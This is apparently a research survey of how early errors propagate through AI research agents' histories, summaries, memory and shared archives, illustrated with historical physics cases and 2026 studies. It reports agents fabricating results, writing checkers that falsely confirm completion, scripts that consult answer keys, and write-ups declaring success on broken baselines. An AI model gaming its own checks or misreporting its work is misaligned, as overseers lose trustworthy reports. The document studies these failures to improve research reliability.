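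With a fully correct history, models of more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100, but their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Larger size therefore helped with long histories but not with wrong ones. Sinha and colleagues call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. They suggest that the model continues the pattern in its context, including its mistakes, in the same way that it follows worked examples in a prompt. This differs from the snowballing in the prime-number questions because the model is not justifying an earlier answer.

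Explicit reasoning removed the effect in Qwen3's thinking models, which reinforcement learning had trained to reason at length before each answer. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step did not remove the effect. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the difference: reinforcement learning rewards a correct result rather than a plausible continuation, and the thinking models' reasoning from earlier turns was no longer in the context. The thinking models also did not refer back to their earlier answers. The task made this easy because the dictionary and every earlier word were still available, so a model could calculate the total again from scratch. A research agent can seldom redo a result with so little work. To redo R1, for example, it would have to relabel several thousand answers.

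A newer test on stronger models was less reassuring. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) planted wrong answers in conversations with GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as if the model had given them, then asked the same question again. Accuracy fell by an average of 36% on coding problems after five wrong answers, and by 37% on problems about shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the shape problems fell even though it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens. On controversial topics, the models reversed their usual position in 28% of responses when the opposite view appeared as their own earlier reply, compared with 18% when it came from the user.

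The running-total experiment required a new answer at every turn, so the model could not copy an earlier one, but Nam and colleagues repeated a question whose wrong answer was already in the context. Both situations arise in research. An agent that trains R2 after compiling R1 has a new task, while an agent that has approved R1's labels and must decide again whether they are sound faces the situation Nam and colleagues tested.

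*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21–55% of their responses, while comparison models did so in 3–15%. But *FoE* (2026), a study of errors inside long reasoning, found that such reflection fixed only a very small share of those errors. When one 8-billion-parameter thinking model worked out several solutions to the same problem, as it often did, it reflected 62.5% less often in the last than in the first.

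### How doubts disappear between agents

A long research program spans many conversations. When an agent's context fills up, its software usually has a model replace the history with a summary, a step known as compaction. Agents also leave notes, memory files and papers for one another. Any of these can repeat an early claim without the doubts that came with it. For example, the agent that compiled R1 might have written that the labels "look right, but a model that always conceals a fact would pass as ignorant". If the summary records only that the labels are right, the next agent has no reason to recheck them.

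In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from compressing an agent's history, using 200 tasks that the agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped each task partway, had one of twelve models summarise the history to about a tenth of its length, and let the agent continue with no more actions than the original run had needed. The agent succeeded 57% of the time on average, and 69% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5. The summariser had presented an unresolved hypothesis as settled in 57% of the failures where the agent stopped early and 46% of those where it ran out of actions. Compressing the history less would probably do less damage.

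A summariser can also introduce false certainty through its own reasoning. Software often asks it for decisions and next steps as well as a record of events. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (Min and Chen, 2026) found that 68% of the to-do items from one widely used summariser had no source in what the agent had observed. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure followed a specific summary entry, and only four of those 29 entries were supported. In one run, a user wanted to send a friend the film titles the friend had asked for. The summariser turned this into an instruction to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had found. The count covers only failures, so it does not show how often agents follow unsupported entries harmlessly. Automatically deleting unsupported entries was a stronger test, and it raised the share of tasks that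 agents solved in all three runs by 2–9%.

Later agents sometimes recover from these mistakes. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes a coding agent that doubted whether it could alter one function of a program and then resolved the doubt. In 26 of 35 summaries under one method, the summariser stated without qualification that the change was impossible. Several runs still overturned a strongly negative summary within a few dozen entries. A coding agent can try the change again and see whether it works, but silent errors give no such feedback.

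Memory software has the same weakness over longer periods. Products such as mem0 and LangMem extract standalone facts from conversations for later use. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave both products conversations in which somebody mentioned that a user, Alice, had become an administrator. Alice later lost that status, but the conversations didn't mention it. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact, and an agent relying on the stored record wrongly approved 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 of 16 with the other. When the conversation included the correction, the agent wrongly approved none.

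Kwon then varied the wording of the stored claim. Five models approved 81% of requests when the note stated flatly that Alice was an administrator. When the note included "probably", two Claude models approved none and the other three approved 24–40%. Adding that the claim came from a user made little difference in four of the five models. The agents responded mainly to how confident the sentence sounded, which is what compression is most likely to change. *Explicit, Not Longer* (Kwon, 2026) cites an earlier count in which 55% of memory entries based on conversational hearsay lost their signs of doubt or source, compared with 7% of those based on business email.

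Published papers can have a similar effect. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) reports that a language model usually judged a paper's main result to be stronger after reading the abstract than after reading the discussion section. The study covered one model and a few journals from one publisher. If the pattern holds more widely, agents that search a shared archive by abstract would overestimate how strong each other's findings are.

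A stored conclusion can also prevent the observation that would correct it. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of a note that a software service failed. An agent that reads the note becomes less likely to try the service again, so it may never learn that the service now works.

### Fresh contexts, separate reviewers and recorded doubts

Reasoning before answering is the easiest remedy, and it works best when the evidence is still in the context. Telling a model to recheck its earlier answers is less reliable. When Sinha and colleagues tried this, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner and their accuracy then collapsed faster. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking. Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted errors. After earlier mistakes, these models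 had 43% higher accuracy than models trained the same way without planted errors, but they did not reliably get better at correcting their own successive attempts.

A fresh context removes the earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that models kept an accurate total for longer when they could see only the most recent turns, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment showed a similar benefit from restarting at a correct value. Both tasks need only one number from earlier steps. A research task needs more information, and whoever provides it may include the error. An agent that restarts with the note "R1's labels are right" keeps the false conclusion but loses the history that might have raised doubts about it. To check R1, the agent should receive the transcripts and the question without the earlier verdict.

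The same applies to a separate reviewer that reads the complete write-up, because the false claim and its justification are then in its context too. The experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that extracting individual claims and asking about each one alone works better. Even then, GPT-4 failed to reject 13% of its false claims, though each could be checked with one division or one look at a list. A reviewer that runs on the same model as the author may also share its blind spots.

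Agents can also record doubts in a form that is more likely to survive compression. Kwon wrote 60 claims in two ways, once with the doubt in brackets and once with it in a labelled field such as "CERTAINTY: unverified", and had models compress them severely. The smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, preserved the doubt in only 30% of cases with labels and 14% with brackets, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 preserved it in 56% and 41%. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) gives an agent separate lists for confirmed facts, hypotheses and open questions. However, the agent never removes a confirmed fact during a task, so a false claim recorded as confirmed would stay on the list.

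An agent also has to act sensibly on a recorded doubt. In Kwon's access experiment, an "unverified" tag had little effect on some models. An instruction to distrust the memory stopped the wrong approvals, but the agents then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct. When Kwon added a staff directory for the agents to consult, all three models in that test made the right decision every time. Kwon made the directory correct by design, so the experiment did not test a second source that contains the same error.

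## When later work exposes an early error and when it hides it

Using a result also tests it, because a false premise should sooner or later lead to a failed prediction, broken code or a contradiction. Later work may therefore expose a mistake that its author never notices. This is the strongest argument against the idea that errors compound. The physiologist Claude Bernard made an early version of the argument in 1865, when he wrote that scientists need not fear a wrong idea because "experiment is there to correct it".

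The argument that later work exposes early errors is most persuasive for results that are used often. If each use has a 10% chance of exposing an error, 50 independent uses have a 99.5% chance of exposing it at least once. The most heavily used premises in a program would then be the most reliable.

A use exposes an error only if the error has an observable effect on the later work, somebody notices the effect, and they trace it to the right premise. If each step has a 50% chance of happening, a single use exposes the error only 12.5% of the time. The figure for 50 uses also assumes that the uses are independent. Some errors have no visible effect on any work that relies on them, so further uses don't make them more likely to be found.

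### Errors with no visible effect

Later work exposes many errors. If R1's file lacked a column, the code that trains R2's detector would crash. If R1's labels were random, the detector would have no pattern to learn and would do no better than chance on answers held back from training. But R1 consistently mislabels one kind of lie, so a detector that learns this mistake will score well on the held-back answers, which have the same wrong labels. An agent might take the good score as evidence that R1 is sound.

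Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give a similar example from databases in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage*. An agent builds an intermediate table without excluding deleted records, then uses it in all its later analyses. Every query runs, but the results are inflated. They call this history error accumulation, meaning that a small early mistake persists in an agent's working state and distorts later steps. The mistake may be in a table, a code edit, a stored hypothesis or a plan. Because later steps treat it as correct, their outputs can agree with one another and still be wrong.

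The French physicist Pierre Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, distinguished between applying a theory and testing it. Somebody who wants to light a bulb measures the battery's voltage and relies on accepted theory for the rest. To test a theory, a physicist derives a prediction from it and sets up conditions in which the prediction could fail. Most reuse in a research program, including training R2 on R1, applies earlier results without testing them. To test R1, an agent could train a model to conceal a known fact under every kind of questioning, then see whether R1's procedure labels the model's answers as lies.

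### Results drawn towards an earlier one

Even a visible effect may go unnoticed, because researchers examine surprising results more closely than expected ones. Richard Feynman's example was Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge. Millikan watched charged oil drops move through air, and his value was slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the viscosity of air. In Feynman's account, which SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) quotes, later physicists who got a much higher number looked for a reason to reject it, but they were less careful when their number was close to Millikan's. Published values therefore rose gradually until they settled at the right one.

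A model with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the accepted value is 10 units too low, and new measurements scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 10 units. Several groups of researchers work in turn. Each takes many measurements, discards any that are more than 15 units from the accepted value, and reports the rest, which are all genuine. Their average becomes the new accepted value. The first group corrects only 5.1 of the 10 units of error, the second brings the total to 7.8, and the third to 9.0.

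The historical record is less tidy than Feynman's story. SciPython collected 17 published values from 1913 to 1951, including these (in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, in which the modern value is 1.6022):

| Year | Physicists | Method | Value | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 | 0.0030 |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 | 0.0023 |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 | 0.0048 |
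| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 | 0.0010 |
| 1935 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6023 | 0.0002 |
| 1936 | Kellström | Oil drops | 1.6071 | 0.0037 |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 | 0.0027 |

Published values for the electron's charge were still close to Millikan's in 1928 but had reached the modern value by 1931, so the record looks more like a jump than a gradual change. However, the collection has a gap between 1917 and 1928, and published values don't show which measurements people threw away. Wadlund's result almost matched Millikan's even though it came from a different method, which used X-rays. Millikan's influence on Wadlund could explain the match, but so could an early fault in the X-ray method.

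Physicists found the error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge by comparing it with a value from X-ray measurements. Millikan's value was about 0.6% too low, more than three times his stated uncertainty. Anyone who repeated his experiment with the same figure for the viscosity of air would have tended to get the same wrong answer. The X-ray method doesn't depend on viscosity. It combines the spacing of atoms in a crystal with the electric charge needed to deposit a known mass of metal. According to NIST, the US standards agency, physicists traced the disagreement to Millikan's viscosity figure only in the later 1930s. That figure rested almost entirely on a measurement by one of his students, so Millikan largely inherited the error.

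A research agent could repeat the pattern Feynman described. If the detector in R4 flags many more lies than the one in R2, the agent will probably look for a bug, but if the two agree, it will probably stop looking. That would make their agreement weaker evidence than it appears, even if the agents had used separate labels.

### A failed prediction does not show which premise is false

Physicists knew for years that the X-ray and oil-drop values disagreed before they found out why. Duhem's best-known argument explains how this can happen. Every prediction depends on other theories besides the hypothesis being tested, including those that explain how the instruments work. If the prediction fails, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the failure doesn't show which.

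Duhem's main example was Newton's theory that light consists of particles. The theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air, but Léon Foucault found that it travels more slowly. The prediction also relied on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the particles, and Duhem thought that physicists could have revised those instead of giving up the theory. François Arago, who had proposed the experiment, had believed that the result would settle the matter. Duhem compared a physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take out each part of a watch and examine it separately.

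When something fails, people usually blame the part they trust least. Duhem observed that physicists in every period accept some hypotheses without testing them and make their corrections elsewhere. This is often reasonable. Suppose an agent believes that the earlier result R1 has a 2% chance of being faulty and its own new code has a 20% chance of containing a bug, and that either fault would make its experiment fail. After a failure, the chance that R1 is faulty rises to only 9%, while the chance of a bug rises to 93% (both could be true), so the agent should check its own code first.

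An early error can stay hidden when the agent can make the resulting failure disappear without finding its cause. Suppose R2's detector misses several lies that an agent planted as a test. The agent could re-examine R1's labels, but it could also lower the score at which the detector flags an answer until it catches the planted lies. The detector now flags many honest answers too, so another agent adds a filter to remove them. Each patch solves the immediate problem but leaves R1 unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe the same habit and say agents rely on it more as runs get longer and their working materials more complex, though they do not measure how often it happens.

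Some local corrections are right. When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, astronomers kept the laws and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. They calculated where the planet should be and found Neptune there. Their correction led to a new prediction, which could have failed. When the agent lowers the detector's threshold until the detector catches lies the agent already knows about, the change leads to no such prediction, although the agent could then test the new threshold on new lies.

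Joy (1979) argues in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* that Duhem's point does not imply that people can always rescue a hypothesis by changing something else. Duhem thought that "good sense" eventually settles such disputes. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the particle theory of light by repeatedly correcting it, but gave up after Foucault's experiment, although logic alone did not require him to. This may accurately describe how physicists decide, but it gives a research agent no rule for when to stop making such corrections.

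### What agents do after their first mistake

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how often agents recover from their own mistakes. They collected 2,518 runs, of which 1,851 were computer-use tasks in a command-line terminal, 565 were software repairs and 102 were biological data analyses. They describe the runs as 20 to 200 steps long, though some were shorter and the biology runs averaged 10 steps.

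A step counted as a mistake if it was a decision that changed something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any solution. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed fairly well on where it occurred, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Rahman and colleagues released 1,423 of the runs as a benchmark called Traverse.

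Agents still solved the task in about 30% of the 1,122 runs with an identifiable first mistake. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes but only 35% of all mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands, were more common overall, but a language model classified most of these as consequences of earlier mistakes. By its count, inherited mistakes rose from 42% of all mistakes in the first third of a run to 61% in the last third. About 84% of failed runs in software and computer use ended on a step that looked correct by itself.

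In software, 40% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3% of steps that followed a correct one. For computer use, the figures were 58% and 5%. As with Chakrabarti's false claims, some of this clustering may only reflect that some tasks were harder than others.

Software agents failed to notice 76% of their first mistakes, yet they solved 72% of the tasks in which they made one. Computer-use agents usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of such tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. A failing test prompts a software agent to change its code, and a passing test confirms the repair, even if the agent never recognises its original mistake. A computer-use agent may realise that something is wrong but have no equivalent way to find and confirm a repair. Within each field, agents that noticed their mistake recovered about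 as often as those that didn't (76% in both groups for software, and 18% against 16% for computer use).

Nobody varied the feedback while keeping the tasks the same, so the computer-use tasks may have been harder to rescue. Rahman and colleagues call the findings on recovery and the contrast between fields directional. The analysis also leaves out 588 failed runs, 43% of all failures, in which no single mistake was decisive. A run counted as "solved" if its result passed the task's check, but in one such run the agent had made up a result instead of computing it. Rahman and colleagues found this kind of fabrication most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check. Another agent that used the made-up result would inherit an undetected error from a run recorded as solved.

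They also tested whether other models could trace a failure to its source. GPT-5.5 recognised 82% of the failed software runs but found the exact first mistake in only 22%, even though it could read the whole record. About two in five of the runs it flagged as failed were sound. The best of the six models tested found the first mistake in 27% of failed software runs and 32% of failed computer-use runs. Accuracy reached 63% on the much shorter biology runs. Newer models may do better, and training helps. Scout, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 1,904 labelled runs, located mistakes more accurately than the much larger models.

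Wang and colleagues recorded far fewer inherited errors. They examined 1,995 failed runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet, and had a language model assign causes from seven categories. One category, history error accumulation, accounted for 0.1% of failures in operating-system tasks, or about one run in 1,282, and none in web, database or robotics tasks. Planning errors were the most common cause in all four types of task.

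Errors may spread more often than these figures suggest. Wang and colleagues report the main cause of each failed run, whereas Rahman and colleagues classified every mistake in a run. For their illustrative examples, Wang and colleagues chose the nearest cause at the point where the run went wrong. If the language model did the same, it would have recorded a bad early plan as a planning error no matter how many later steps relied on it. Rahman and colleagues have a category for treating a flawed earlier result as correct, but it belongs to a group that makes up only 1.2% of the mistakes they classified. Readers who looked only at the categories named for inherited errors would miss most of those errors in both studies.

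### When reuse corrects errors and when it entrenches them

One failed experiment is weak evidence that R1 is faulty, but several can be strong evidence. In the earlier example, a single failure raised the chance that R1 was faulty from 2% to 9%. If two agents use R1 independently and both fail, the chance rises to 34%. It reaches 72% after three failures and 98% after five. To detect the error this way, agents have to report their failures in a shared place before patching them, and somebody has to look for what the failed experiments have in common. The experiments' other faults must also be independent. Five agents that run on the same model might all write the same bug and wrongly conclude that R1 caused the failures.

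Reuse is most likely to correct an error when different kinds of work rely on the same premise and at least some of that work can clearly fail. It also helps if agents have already verified the other premises, because that leaves fewer possible sources of the fault. Software with good tests often meets these conditions, but research on whether AI systems are honest often doesn't, because its feedback is weak.

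Reuse entrenches an error when later work takes its tests from the same faulty source, as R2 does, or when agents accept results because they match earlier ones. Each new use also makes R1 harder to withdraw, which gives agents a reason to patch it instead. Whole fields of human science have relied on a flawed finding for years under similar conditions.

Successful uses can also make agents too confident to recognise a later warning. Suppose R2 and R4 appear to work, so the agents lower their estimate of the chance that R1 is faulty from 2% to 0.1%. The next failure would then raise it to only 0.5%, and they would almost certainly look elsewhere for the cause. But the successes should not have changed the estimate, because both detectors would have scored just as well on R1's held-back answers if the labels were wrong. Lowering it would be justified if wrong labels would probably have made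 R2 and R4 fail.

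## What AI research systems have done with their own earlier output

Research agents have built on one another's papers since at least 2025, so there is some direct evidence of the effects. Sharing has produced gains, most clearly where an outside measurement determines which results are good. Individual papers have often contained serious faults, but researchers have traced few of those faults into later work.

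### Gains from sharing papers and code

In AgentRxiv, an early test by Schmidgall and Moor, agents looked for better ways to make a language model solve 500 competition mathematics problems. They uploaded papers to a shared archive and searched it for earlier ones. Agents with access to their earlier papers raised the model's accuracy by 11.4% relative to its starting level, more than agents without access did. When several groups of agents shared the archive, the gain was 13.7%. The agents could test every idea on the same problems, so a bad idea from the archive would lead to a poor score.

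Open-ended research has no such score. In Station, the system that Du and Chung described in October 2026, six agents work for 300 rounds and publish to a shared archive. New agents cannot read the archive for their first 20 rounds and work only from any notes an earlier agent left them. Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions of three conference papers, withheld the answers, and counted how many of each paper's ten or so findings they rediscovered. Station recovered 62.7% on average, while two systems that coordinate their agents centrally recovered between 14% and 21%.

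The archive's share of that advantage is unknown, because the systems differ in many other ways. Du and Chung removed two other features from Station: a supervising agent that holds the others to their chosen projects, and a periodic self-assessment. Recovery on one task fell from 75.8% to 57.9%. The agents still had the archive, but they were less likely to build on earlier discoveries. For example, they identified what a game-playing network represented internally but often failed to use that finding to change the network's behaviour.

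The recovery rate counts true findings that reach the final report with evidence. A false paper in the archive would lower the rate only by diverting agents from a true finding, so the rate is weak evidence about how often agents relied on false premises. Du and Chung suggest that the competing systems chose unsuitable things to measure at the start of the game-playing task, which hindered their later analyses.

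In another Station run, agents produced a short chain of dependent results on subliminal learning, where one model picks up a trait from another, such as a preference for cats, by training on unrelated data such as strings of digits. The agents varied the rank of the training, which limits how complex a change the training can make to the model, and found that the trait transferred best at a middle rank. They then traced most of the transferred trait to a few directions of change in the early layers, and restored transfer at a high rank by training only those layers.

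Human researchers had independently reported the first two findings. But Du and Chung also cite a July 2026 post in which Lawrence Feng argues that the transfer happens at every rank, given the right learning rate and enough data. If Feng is right, the agents may have explained and repaired a failure caused by their training settings rather than by the rank.

The agents that Chen and colleagues built at Anthropic had much stronger feedback. They worked on ten undesirable behaviours, including deception and flattery. For all ten, the method at the top of the shared leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

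### What a score can and cannot correct

An objective score limits the build-up of errors because fewer steps separate a result from the evidence for it. Suppose an agent at Anthropic extends code that has been copied and modified fifty times. A separate evaluator loads the newly trained model and measures its behaviour, so the new score depends on the benchmarks and the evaluator but not on the fifty earlier scores. If the agent has inherited a harmful bug, the score will usually be poor and other agents will have little reason to copy the method.

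Scoring a method does not test the explanation of why it works. An agent may write that its method works by making the model more honest when it actually makes the model more cautious. Later agents can accept the wrong explanation and still get good scores.

When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise. The agents would have been building on results that raised the score but did not improve the behaviour it was supposed to measure. The full system therefore combines several benchmarks in a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the score on any one of them does not improve.

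Picking the highest score introduces another error. Chen and colleagues point out that their best method came from roughly 150 noisy evaluations, so its score is probably too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only through noise, the top score would on average exceed the true value by about 2.6 standard deviations. An agent that extends the leading method starts from that overestimate. A new measurement removes it, and Chen and colleagues provide one by auditing the chosen method in simulated conversations that were not used to choose it.

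Agents also build tools to judge their own progress, and a score may not show that such a tool is broken. The agents in *Organon* (2026) repeatedly revised their own problem-solving programs, and in every run they corrected at least one earlier tool or revision. In a puzzle about assembling trees, one agent wrote a check for new versions that performed worse than the ones before them. The check never flagged anything because it counted every legal output as a completed tree. After the agent corrected it, the check found a version that had lost twelve completed trees.

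The agents found such faults by using the records each component kept to compare what it had done with what it was supposed to do. *Organon* notes that the score alone would not have revealed several of the discrepancies. In twelve runs, the agents also withdrew an earlier revision altogether.

### A society of 936 agents

The largest experiment on shared research so far is *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues released in November 2026. According to Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 936 agents wrote 936 studies over twelve weeks. The experiment grew from one laboratory to five and then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents posted their studies to a shared server and exchanged about 9,500 messages. Most of the studies were about language models small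 enough for other agents to rerun the experiments.

The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them. Other agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. This is good evidence against invented figures in those claims, but weaker evidence that the claims are true, since a number can match its file even if the experiment that produced the file was faulty.

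In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents also publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all and often within hours of announcing them. Few other results can depend on a claim at that stage, so an early correction leaves little other work to fix.

Reviews were much less reliable when the reviewer read only the text. One laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its text-only referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because these disclosed the limitation. If half of all drafts were faulty, an objection would raise the chance that a given draft was faulty only from 50% to 52%.

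The referees' criticisms became far more useful when a guest editor tested them, turning 276 of them into scripts and running these on the studies' data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) and a fifth of the minor ones (24 of 120) proved strong enough to overturn a study's main conclusion. The text-only referees could therefore suggest worthwhile checks, though they could not tell which papers would fail them.

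Reading the code was also an effective check. When a credit shortage stopped the referees, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious mismatch between the code and the paper's claims in each within 15 minutes. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key, and another script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. The editor's warning prompted another agent to check its own submission, and it found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent withdrew the paper.

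The agents had more trouble interpreting their numbers. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported a null result, they treated the lack of a statistically significant effect as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect. Suppose that half of the effects agents look for are real, and that an experiment detects a real effect half the time and gives a false alarm 5% of the time. After a null result, there is still a 34% chance that the effect exists. A later agent that reads only the abstract would probably assume the effect doesn't exist and not retest it.

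Agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries. In one case they plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. A ledger could not have caught this silent error, because the plotted numbers matched the saved files.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) describes the agents' research as more rigorous than human research but less original. Maier gives two reasons to be cautious about the rigour finding. First, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human ones. Second, the ratings came from two Gemini models that read only the text. All 21 text-only AI judges tested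 elsewhere in the same experiment failed a simple check that used scrambled text.

Maier also reports that citation chains among the agents' studies were no deeper than a random baseline would predict, which suggests that agents rarely pursued a finding through a long series of follow-up studies. The chains could still have been several citations long. If each of 936 studies cited one earlier study at random, the last would on average be about seven citations from the first. Citations are only a rough guide to what a study relies on, however, because a study may mention a paper without relying on it or reuse code without citing its source.

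The experiment is therefore a limited test of how errors compound. If few results became premises for later ones, errors had few chances to spread, and their absence from later work would not show that the agents' checks had stopped them. No one has yet observed sustained compounding of either knowledge or error at this scale.

Sharing also caused a problem that does not depend on long chains. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring. Chen and colleagues, however, saw only a slight decline in the variety of their agents' ideas, and scores kept improving. An early leader with a lucky score would do more damage when agents converge this way, because more of the later work would start from it.

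### Faults found in single papers

Other studies have looked for faults in agents' papers but have not tracked what happened to the papers afterwards. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to 15 of the scientists' own papers and set the conditions each follow-up had to meet. Nine agents each attempted every follow-up, with no time limit and up to five rounds of review and revision. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check.

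The table lists the three most common integrity defects and two rarer ones. Some papers had several of them. The last column describes what another agent could inherit if it used the paper.

| Defect | Papers | Possible false premise |
|---|---|---|
| The paper does not match its code | 90 | A method that works differently from its description |
| Reported numbers contradict the evidence | 85 | A wrong figure to build on or compare against |
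| The paper claims work that was never done | 68 | A test that nobody ran |
| The paper misreports the results of an existing method | 15 | A false standard for judging new methods |
| The code contains results written in by hand | 2 | A finding that no experiment produced |

The check was strict, and a paper failed if it broke any one of the conditions. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, judged each paper four times. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in the same papers, notes that the judge had to justify each verdict in writing and point to evidence. GPT-6 Astra was also the most successful of the nine agents, with 11 of its 15 papers passing, so it may have missed faults that it tends to make itself. Six of GPT-5.6 Sol's papers passed, as did four of Claude Opus 5.5's. No papers by the other six agents, including Claude Opus 5, passed, which suggests that models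 are improving quickly.

Even at the best pass rate, GPT-6 Astra's 73%, the chain formula gives five papers in a row only a 21% chance of all passing. But many of the defects might not matter to the next paper, and nobody in this experiment tried to build on the papers.

Lee and colleagues also compared longer and shorter runs by the same agent and found no clear association between run length and integrity defects. If errors built up steadily with time, the longer runs should have had more defects. The test is weak because it covered only 15 tasks, which differed in difficulty as well as length.

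Several other studies report faults in single outputs. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) put AI research systems under pressure to complete a task, and they fabricated or misrepresented something in 34.2% of 231 runs. In Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues' *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents handled all the engineering for two research questions, including hundreds of experiments, but an expert reviewer criticised one of the papers for generalising too far from limited experiments. The research group Epoch AI similarly reported in October 2026 that agents' write-ups overstated their results. A later agent that relied on such a write-up could repeat the exaggeration even if every number in it was correct.

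### Errors that passed into later steps

Researchers have traced a few errors from their source into later work, mostly within a single project. One of the clearest examples comes from the 64 runs that Lee and colleagues read in detail. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its program for launching experiments included them at only one. The agent then wrote a checker to confirm that every experiment had run, but the checker compared completed runs against the launcher's list instead of the original plan. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started.

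The agent kept relying on the checker in later reviews. Further reviews could not have exposed the omission, because the list and the checker had the same fault, but comparing the results with the original plan would have revealed it at once. Lee and colleagues found some form of lenient checking in 58 of the 64 runs. In 34, the agent identified a requirement it had not met, but wrote up the shortfall or carried on instead of fixing it.

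Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe a longer cascade of errors in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*. They gave a group of agents four research ideas, including a new way to train a world model, a network that predicts how an environment will respond to actions. The agents needed to compare this method with an existing system called Dreamer. Their instructions mentioned modern machine-learning practices, so the coding agent rewrote Dreamer with a different software library instead of using the original code.

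The rewritten version replaced the real rewards from the environment with zeros. As a result, the part of the system that estimates future rewards had nothing to learn from, and the part that chooses actions became unstable. The plots showed zeros and the evaluation measures became meaningless. A separate bug kept the new training signal from reaching the network it was supposed to improve. The coding agent still announced that the hypothesis was confirmed, because the new method had matched the old one's performance.

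Comparing the two methods could not reveal the fault, because the new method was a modification of the broken baseline and they could both fail together. A later evaluation step found it by comparing the agents' version of the baseline with published benchmarks, which showed that the agents' version scored 95% lower. The evaluation also found that the original plan was based on training on fixed data, whereas Dreamer has to learn by acting in its environment, so correcting the rewards alone would not have saved the experiment.

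Trehan and Chopra made only four attempts, with models from 2025, so their work shows how such a cascade happens but not how often. They also found that agents tended to declare success because the agents judged experiments from earlier report files rather than the raw logs. In the one attempt that succeeded, the agents' proposed method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training failed early on, so they changed the question to why it failed. A conference for AI-written research accepted the resulting paper, although a person had to point out some meaningless output that the agents had missed.

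*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) describes an agent that predicts the product of a reaction and then calculates several of the product's properties. The predicted product is wrong, and some of the calculations give inconsistent results. The agent repeats the calculations instead of reconsidering the product, and its final answer rests on the original mistake. The paper uses this case study to promote a different type of language model, which corrects the product first, so the case may not represent how ordinary agents usually behave.

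In *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*, Mukherjee (2026) reports for BioPharma Dive on a chemistry agent that was checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts. The agent made a small error and kept going. *Mozi* (2026) describes how an early mistake could undermine a longer project. If an agent chose a protein form that has nothing to do with the disease, every later search for molecules that act on it would be scientifically worthless. *Mozi* bases this argument on how drug discovery works and does not measure how often agents make such mistakes.

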